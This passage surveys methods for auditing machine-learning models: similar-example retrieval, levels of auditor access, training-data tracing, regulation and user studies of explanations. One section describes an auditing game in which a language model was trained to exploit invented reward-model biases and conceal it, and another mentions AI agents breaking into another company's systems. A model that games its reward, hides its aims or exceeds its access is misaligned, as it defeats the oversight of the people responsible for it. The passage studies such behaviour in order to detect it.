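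To test whether the shares indicate reliability, Schmaltz and Beam kept only predictions whose nearest example of the four was a true positive, and then also required a minimum share. The table gives the precision and recall of the predicted codes, in percent.

| Predictions kept | Precision, 50 codes | Recall, 50 codes | Precision, all 8,921 codes | Recall, all 8,921 codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
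| All | 76.5 | 58.6 | 72.7 | 34.3 |
| Nearest example is a true positive | 78.4 | 50.1 | 78.5 | 26.3 |
| The same, with a share above 0.4 | 87.1 | 20.8 | 81.5 | 20.3 |
| The same, with a share above 0.6 | 98.4 | 1.8 | 88.5 | 7.1 |

With 50 codes, about a third of the predictions that the basic rule rejected were wrong, compared with just under a quarter of all predictions. With all 8,921 codes, about 42 percent of the rejected predictions were wrong, compared with about 27 percent of all predictions. A nearest example that isn't a true positive is therefore a reason to check the prediction more closely, but most such predictions are still correct. A very high share is much more informative but rare. With 50 codes, the strictest rule found fewer than 2 percent of the codes it should have found.

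A prediction can also be wrong when the nearest training example is a true positive. For the overdose patient, the classifier also predicted the code for inserting a breathing tube, based on the word "intubation". The nearest training example contained the same word and had that code. But the hospital had given the test note a different code, for mechanical ventilation, so the prediction counted as an error. Schmaltz and Beam attribute the mismatch to how specific the coders chose to be.

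In another note, a wrong prediction had a false positive as its nearest example. This is probably the most useful kind of match for an audit, because it shows the classifier making the same mistake twice and gives the auditor two texts to compare before writing matched inputs. The figures in the table show that nearby examples give some information about whether a prediction is correct, but not that the matched word caused the prediction.

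### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or hidden vectors. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including weights and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model's development, such as code, documentation and training data.

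The table applies this to the search for similar texts.

| What the auditor has | How the auditor can find similar texts | What the results support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Word overlap or a separate embedding model | Ideas for tests, but no claim about which texts the examined model treats as alike |
| Representations | Nearest neighbours among the model's own vectors | Which of the texts searched the model represents alike |
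| Weights and gradients | Gradient similarity | Which texts would affect each other's outputs in further training |
| Training data as well | The same searches over training texts, and influence scores | Possible causes, which retraining can check if the model is small enough |

The usual names for these levels vary in meaning between papers. Casper and colleagues put training data in a separate category, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access. The latter paper also uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for access that includes hidden vectors and even fine-tuning. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box" whether a nearest-neighbour search was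 possible, so an audit report should list what the auditor received.

Researchers disagree about how much auditors can learn from a model's outputs alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues object that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from outputs alone, so auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant. Both points fit the procedure above, since the final test needs only outputs, and similar texts found with deeper access help auditors guess better which inputs to test.

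In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested what deeper access adds. They trained small neural networks to do the auditor's job and varied how much of the examined model these networks could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. More queries and larger networks mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to hidden layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had answered one query with the response to another. Access to a single hidden layer mattered most for detecting lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

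None of these tasks involved retrieving similar texts, but the first resembles the last step of the audit, where the auditor compares outputs for two groups of comments. For that step, a regulator would do better to negotiate for more queries than for deeper access. For retrieval, extra queries can't replace the model's own vectors, because outputs don't determine which texts a model represents alike.

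A developer can give an auditor most of the benefits of white-box access without handing over the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any computation on the model but can't copy its weights. This would be enough for every search in the table's second and third rows. The auditor would send in a program and a set of texts and receive a matrix of similarity scores.

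### Auditing with a separate test set

If the developer withholds the training data, the auditor can still search their own collection to see which texts the model treats as alike. A search can only return what the collection contains, so both classes need to cover the groups and subjects at issue. If none of the auditor's harmless comments mention Muslims, the nearest neighbours of a wrongly hidden comment about Ramadan will be about something else, and the auditor may never think of the right rule. The best source is the forum's own comments, labelled by annotators whom the developer did not choose. Newly written comments are also useful because the model can't have seen them in training.

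It makes sense for the auditor to split the collection in half before looking at any results. The auditor uses one half to retrieve pairs and think of rules, and leaves the other unread until there is a rule to check. The auditor then uses that second half to test whether the classifier makes more mistakes on comments that fit the rule than on others. This protects against reading too much into a few texts, but only matched inputs can separate the suspected feature from others that tend to accompany it.

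The auditor also needs to know what cosine counts as close, since 0.9 may be ordinary for the model. The auditor can judge this by computing the cosines between a few thousand random pairs from the collection. If a query's nearest neighbour is no closer than a typical random pair, the collection contains nothing similar to the query.

An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can still use a separate embedding model to find similar texts in the collection, though these will often differ from the texts the examined model treats as similar. A rule found this way is no worse if it passes the test on matched inputs, but the auditor will probably have to try more rules before finding one that passes.

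### Searching training data for a planted objective

Training data is most valuable when the auditor wants to know where a behaviour came from. In a 2025 auditing game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

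*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the planted objective in more detail. It concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in all reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the language model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model knowingly exploits errors in its scoring.

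Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target and a newer language model as the auditor. When the auditor could search only the general text from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. It did worse with access to all the training data. It then mostly searched data from the later stages, which it seemed to treat as the likely source of a fault.

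This search is by subject and requires no information about which texts the model treats as alike. It also works only if a document in the training data describes the fault. Real data will rarely contain such a document, and an auditor who doesn't already suspect the reward model has no reason to search for one.

Earlier automated auditors succeeded using a sparse autoencoder, but only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. The same may be true of other features learned from the data being investigated.

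Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method doesn't need the training data. One copy of the examined model learns to describe a hidden vector in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. Auditors with these descriptions identified the planted objective even when they could not search any training data. This weakens the case that an auditor must have the data, but the method requires the model's weights, since the describing model starts as a copy. The descriptions contain many false details, so the researchers use them to form hypotheses, which they check by other means. They also extended earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, so their success rates are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

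They applied the same approach to a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. An auditor can thus use a description of the model's behaviour to decide what to search for. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be the direct way to confirm that they were the cause.

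### Tracing a response to a document

Some tools search the training data for the source of a particular response. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public and contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest passages in a response that occur word for word in the data, keeps the ones that are long and contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents that contain each one.

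The search is fast because an index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Identical passages are therefore next to each other in the index, and finding one is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For an average response of 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match the text of a response. It doesn't use the model's vectors or gradients, so it doesn't measure which texts the model treats as alike, and it would return the same documents if a person had typed the response. Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret a match as a cause of the response or as support for it. A match does prove that the passage was in the training data, which a similarity score does not, so the tool is useful for checking whether a seemingly original phrase or calculation is a copy.

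Small changes in wording can make a search for matching text fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the long matches into short ones that occur in many documents, and that after the renaming, the true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to find the source of a model's answer when the wording offers few clues. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine existing models further on these articles and variants of them. They then asked each model questions about the articles. Because the facts are invented, the model can only have learned them from this material.

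The candidates included decoys that keep an article's subject, names and style but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that only looks for similar texts will rank these decoys highly. Li and colleagues also disguised the questions, for example by adding unrelated text or asking them indirectly. The table shows the percentage of responses with a genuine source among the ten highest-ranked documents, averaged over the nine models.

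| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The first column favors text search because it shows the best of eleven methods, chosen separately for each model and form of question, and an auditor would not know in advance which method to use.

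SteerFuse combines an ordinary text search with a score from inside the model:

score(D) = cos(W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ, v_D).

v_D is the average hidden vector as the model reads document D, and each W is the row of numbers the output layer uses to score one of the m tokens in the response. A high score means that moving the model's hidden vectors towards those of the document should make the response more likely. This score is closer to model similarity than a text search is, but the combination was on average only 2.0 percentage points better than the stronger of its two parts.

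ScoringModel, a small network trained on responses whose source is known, did best throughout, but an auditor of a commercial model has no such responses to train it on. The candidate collection was also tiny compared with real training data. Even with these advantages, the best method missed the source of more than 80 percent of the answers to indirect questions. Li and colleagues describe a high ranking as evidence that a document supports the response, but warn against treating it as proof of what caused the response.

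### What outsiders can obtain in 2026

Few outside auditors can run any of these searches on a leading commercial model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access to give, and auditors can often only query the model. The paper calls outside access to model internals and training data "currently highly limited". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also finds that external researchers often have to rely on outputs, while internal teams may see everything. Unless outside researchers study a model with open weights, they can usually use only an embedding model and matched inputs.

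Auditors' access can remain limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Because the researchers could not query the model, they could not run even the matched-input test.

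The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, but doesn't mention training data. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which arguably covers parts of the data. For high-risk systems, a separate category that includes many hiring tools, Article 74 explicitly gives authorities access to the training, validation and test data where their task requires it. Independent researchers have neither the Commission's powers nor those of the authorities.

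Developers give trade secrecy and privacy as reasons for refusing access. Both concerns have some basis. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people extracted training data, or copied a model's abilities, through ordinary queries. Explanation by similar examples makes the privacy problem worse because it is meant to show someone the texts. In the hospital study, the explanation of one patient's code is a passage from another patient's record. Schmaltz and Beam could use these records because names and other identifying details had been removed and the data came with a data use agreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even a search of public training data can expose personal information.

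*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies and the people whose texts they use have conflicting interests. A writer may want to know whether a model learned from their work, while the company may prefer not to pay for that work. Commercial services don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't trace a response to it.

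Casper and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive material during an audit with secure research rooms, restricted programming interfaces and legal agreements. An auditor could search for similar examples on the developer's premises, read the retrieved texts there, and publish only the suspected rule and the results of testing it on newly written inputs. Readers could then repeat that test without seeing the training texts. Goyal and colleagues point out that evaluators who work inside a company get more access but are less independent than a larger group of outsiders.

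## Whether similar examples help people judge a model

An audit that starts from retrieved examples depends on a person interpreting them correctly. User studies of explanations measure up to three things: whether people trust the model more, predict its answers better, and find its faults. Auditors mainly need to find faults, but none of the studies described here directly measured whether similar texts help people find them.

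### Trust, prediction and fault-finding

Researchers measure trust by asking people how far they trust a model, or by counting how often people accept its answers. They measure prediction with forward simulation, in which people see an input with an explanation and guess the model's answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants did this for a simulated classifier of measurements over time. They learned the classifier's answer after each guess in 20 practice rounds, then completed 20 test rounds without that feedback. The researchers varied how accurately the explanations marked the part of the input that decided the answer, from 100 down to 55 percent. A study of similar texts could vary the accuracy of its explanations by swapping some retrieved texts for random ones. To measure fault-finding, researchers would plant a fault in a model and count how many people find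 it and how many report faults that aren't there.

The most recent studies tested other kinds of explanation, but they show that these results can diverge. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated both their understanding and their trust higher when a language model explained a chart about another model's prediction. Trust rose by 0.255 on the study's scale, and about 0.24 of that was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. The ratings don't measure whether people actually understood the model.

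People can also become less confident as they get better at predicting a model's output. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict the output of text classifiers. On AG News, they were right about 71 percent of the time without explanations. Several existing methods that explain a prediction through general concepts raised this accuracy, but people were generally less confident when using them.

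*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) separates people's accuracy from false trust, meaning their acceptance of wrong answers. Among people who couldn't solve a problem themselves, two forms of explanation led to similar accuracy, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with one of them.

Similar examples are especially likely to raise trust without helping people find faults. A search by gradient cosine almost always returns texts with the predicted label. If a classifier wrongly hides a Ramadan recipe, the reader may see five texts labelled "toxic", which look like evidence for the decision. A comment that really is toxic would produce much the same list, so the lists encourage the reader to accept both predictions without helping to tell which one is wrong.

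### Judging hotel reviews with similar reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) ran one of the few experiments with similar texts that included a comparison group. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. A linear classifier got 87 percent of the same reviews right. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. In the conditions with examples, participants also saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data.

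| Help given | Participants' accuracy, in percent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.1 |
| The classifier's prediction | 61.9 |
| The prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| The prediction and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| The prediction and a statement that the classifier is about 87 percent accurate | 74.6 |

People shown similar reviews without the model's prediction didn't do significantly better than people given no help. Lai and Tan suggest that comparing whole texts is hard and that people struggle to estimate how similar two texts are.

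The gain from 61.9 to 69.7 percent looks like evidence that the examples helped people judge. But suppose that people follow the classifier equally often whether it is right or wrong, in a share t of cases. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so their accuracy is

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t).

If people follow the classifier 66 percent of the time, their accuracy is the 61.9 percent in the table, and if they follow it about 77 percent of the time, it is 69.7 percent. The whole gain could therefore come from people following the classifier more often, without getting any better at noticing its mistakes. If the classifier were right only 60 percent of the time, the same increase in following it would raise people's accuracy by about 2 points.

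Other results from the experiment support this reading. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones in every condition that showed predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant when they saw similar reviews. Highlighting random words also raised trust, though less than real highlights did. People followed the classifier in 73.4 percent of cases with random highlights and 78.7 percent with real ones. Even telling people that the classifier was only 50 percent accurate made them follow it more than telling them nothing.

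Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose a measure of excessive trust that suits such data. They divide the information that people's answers carry about the model's predictions by the information they carry about the correct labels:

T = I(people's answers, model's predictions) / I(people's answers, correct labels).

I is mutual information, which is 0 when knowing one set of labels doesn't help to guess the other. A T above 1 means people's answers share more information with the model's predictions than with the true labels. The original definition divides both quantities by the average response time, which cancels out because both use the same answers. For Lai and Tan's real highlights, T is about 1.7, assuming people and the classifier handled both kinds of review equally well. Someone who always followed the classifier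 would have a T of about 2.3.

### Whether people see the model's own mistakes

Researchers disagree about whether examples make people too trusting. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on predictions, including incorrect ones. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples were better than highlighted features at helping people accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

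The difference may arise because participants in the 2023 study could see whether the AI had classified the examples correctly. Two wrong classifications were a strong warning that the AI was unreliable. Lai and Tan mention no such information in their experiment. An audit report should therefore print the model's prediction beside each retrieved example's label. This works best with held-out texts, because the classifier hasn't learned their labels.

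### Predicting a similarity score from analogies

Similar examples can also help people predict a model's output, though the results of the main study on text could have a simpler explanation. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) explained a model that scores how far apart two sentences are in meaning. The query is therefore a pair of sentences, and so is each retrieved example, which they call an analogy.

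One query was a pair of sentences about foreign companies logging and fishing without controls. The sentences said nearly the same thing, but one also mentioned a "dolphin scheme", and the model gave them a distance of 0.19. The analogy was a pair about Singapore's trade with the United States, with a distance of 0.21. One of its sentences added that Singapore is a small city-state. The two pairs cover different subjects, but in each pair one sentence contains extra context.

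The method looks for analogies z that keep

(distance of z − distance of the query)² + λ₁ × (1 − cosine between the two changes)

small, and it also rewards variety among them. Here "change" means the vector of the second sentence minus that of the first, so the cosine is high if the sentences differ in a similar way.

In the user study, 41 people, mostly with backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics, predicted whether the model would rate two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Each person answered 30 questions about ten sentence pairs. Analogies and one form of word-based explanation led to significantly more correct predictions than the other three methods. The study had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show how much any method improved on people's own guesses.

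Participants also saw the model's distance for each analogy, and the method had chosen the analogies partly because their distances were close to the query's. One query in the paper, about men playing a harp and a keyboard, has a distance of 0.38, and its three analogies have distances of 0.40, 0.19 and 0.59, which average 0.39. Someone could get such a question right by averaging the numbers without reading the sentences. Ramamurthy and colleagues say other evidence shows that participants used their own judgement. But one participant said it may be useful when all three examples fall in the same class, which suggests that at least some people relied on the scores. Repeating the study without the distances would show how much the sentences helped.

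### What readers said about AIDE

Nematov and colleagues asked 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate explanations produced by AIDE, their method for choosing supporting and opposing examples. For wrong predictions, 88 percent of participants with advanced knowledge of machine learning and 67 percent of those with intermediate knowledge agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction. Nearly equal shares of the two groups, 88 and 87 percent, said it helped them see how to improve the model. Opposing examples were less popular with the advanced group (63 percent) than with the intermediate group (80 percent).

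These ratings show that readers liked the explanations, but not that anyone found a fault, because participants weren't asked to find one. Nematov and colleagues left out other methods because participants might have guessed which one the researchers preferred. But they could have hidden the methods' names, as Ramamurthy's group did. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether randomly chosen texts would have got similar ratings. One question also refers to "groups of images", so the ratings aren't only about text.

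### When a pair looks unrelated

A person may see nothing in common between two texts that a model treats as alike. For example, the inference model matched a claim about courtship dances with one about heated hotel pools. Both claims add a detail that the text before them doesn't settle, but a reader could easily dismiss this faithful example as a failed search. Another reader might accept the match because they think the model connects both texts with tourism, which sounds reasonable but is probably wrong.

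Researchers can make the same mistake. Nematov and colleagues used AIDE to explain why a classifier called a text message spam. The message wonders about thousands of old ladies with tattoos in 40 years' time. Two of the three supporting examples are jokes, about drivers and about children who fear the dark, while the third tells somebody that they have made life special. The researchers concluded that whoever labelled the data had probably treated aphorisms as spam. They may be right, but a reader has to ignore the third example, which isn't an aphorism, to reach that conclusion, and they report no test of the rule on new messages.

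People can also make good guesses from a few texts. One of Lai and Tan's participants noticed that a deceptive training review used "my" and "I" a lot, and judged other reviews by the same pattern. The classifier had highlighted those words, so the participant's rule matched something the classifier used.

A pair of texts may also look unrelated because the method failed. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, influential examples often lacked the property under study. Reading the texts more closely can't show whether the method failed.

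Replacing human readers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *LoRIF* used a language model to rate the top example for 1,000 queries per model, to estimate how useful the examples would be to people. The paper acknowledges that the ratings measure relevance of wording or task, and that the judge may have its own biases. Such a judge would probably give the hotel example a low rating.

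An easy precaution is to mix random pairs in with the retrieved ones without telling readers which are which. If readers name a shared feature for nine of ten retrieved pairs and eight of ten random ones, their explanations are little evidence. If they name one for nine retrieved pairs but only two random ones, the shared features are worth testing on new inputs.

### Training representations to match people's judgements

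Another response is to change the representations so that neighbours look similar to people. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, did this by combining ordinary class labels with human judgements about which of two examples is closer to a third. A common way to train on such judgements is to add the penalty

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

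where a is the example to be matched, p is the one people judged closer, n is the other one, d is the distance between their representations, and m is the margin by which p should be closer.

Liu and colleagues report that people found the resulting neighbours more similar and made better decisions with them, improving by 17.8 percent on a butterfly recognition task. The researchers wanted to help people make their own decisions, so showing examples that people can use makes sense.

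The same training can remove the evidence that an audit needs. Suppose the forum's classifier hides a harmless Ramadan recipe (a) because it treats the recipe like an abusive comment about Muslims (n), at a distance of 0.5. A harmless recipe for Christmas biscuits (p) is at a distance of 2. People would say that the two recipes are more alike, so with a margin of 1 the penalty is 2.5, and training moves the recipes closer together and the abusive comment further away. The reader then sees the biscuit recipe, which makes sense as a match, instead of the abusive comment that showed the classifier's confusion, although the classifier on the forum still hides the Ramadan recipe.

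This drawback disappears if the developer deploys the retrained model, because the neighbours then come from the model that makes the decisions. But an auditor would have to examine that model afresh, since it is a different one. A compromise for the existing model is to retrieve the 50 texts nearest to the query and let people choose the five they find easiest to relate to it. The model still treats all five as similar to the query. But this selection favours similarities people already expect, so the auditor should also read the top few texts in the original ranking.

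### What practitioners ask for

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed six developers and four users of machine learning systems in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. None knew of explanations that trace a prediction to training data, but most liked the idea.

A doctor wanted to see similar cases to judge how far to trust a prediction, but called looking into training data a luxury that takes time. The doctor said going back and forth with the system would be "absolutely unrealistic", and that highlighted areas on a lung scan don't explain why the model chose one diagnosis over another. Cases with different labels could help answer that question. Developers were more interested in finding mislabelled or unusual data, and one doubted they would learn much from a single example from a large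 dataset.

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, reanalysed the same ten interviews and added a survey of 31 developers. The developers imagined having to fix one error in a bird classifier and one in a credit-scoring model, and chose what they wanted to see about the training data. In 64 percent of their answers they asked for ten examples, the maximum, and nobody asked for only one or two. They said a group of examples gave them an overview and let them check their ideas about the error. Some also wanted the list kept short enough to handle.

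The participants didn't agree on what should make an example relevant. About 38 percent of the answers favoured the effect of removing the example, 39 percent the effect of giving it more weight, and 23 percent the effect of changing its label. Developers usually chose based on what they suspected had gone wrong. Some participants pointed out that one error may belong to a group of similar errors, which is a good reason to retrieve examples for several related queries.

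### How far this applies to auditors

None of the studies described here tested professional auditors. Schmidt and Biessmann write that explanations can more than double "audit productivity", but they use the term for how fast and accurately crowdworkers reproduce a model's labels, so their result is weak evidence that explanations help people find faults in the model.

Auditors probably also trust a prediction more when it comes with details, since random highlights had this effect on people who had no stake in the classifier. The effect may be weaker in people whose job is to look for errors. Lai and Tan's participants were also guessing on a task that people can barely do unaided, whereas an auditor can usually tell whether a comment is abusive without the classifier's help. That makes it easier to notice a wrong prediction, but not much easier to work out why the classifier made it.

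Some of what developers want from similar examples also applies to auditors. Auditors too investigate errors and can use groups of examples, and they can spend more time on a case than a doctor can. But a developer who suspects the wrong text can find out by removing it and retraining the model, while an auditor usually has to convince other people with the evidence available, and a wrong guess can end up in a published report.

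An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could train several classifiers with different planted cues and give auditors the same amount of time with each. The auditors would see retrieved texts for some classifiers and random texts for others, and could only query the rest. Counting the cues they found and the false alarms they raised would show whether similar examples are worth the time it takes to read them.
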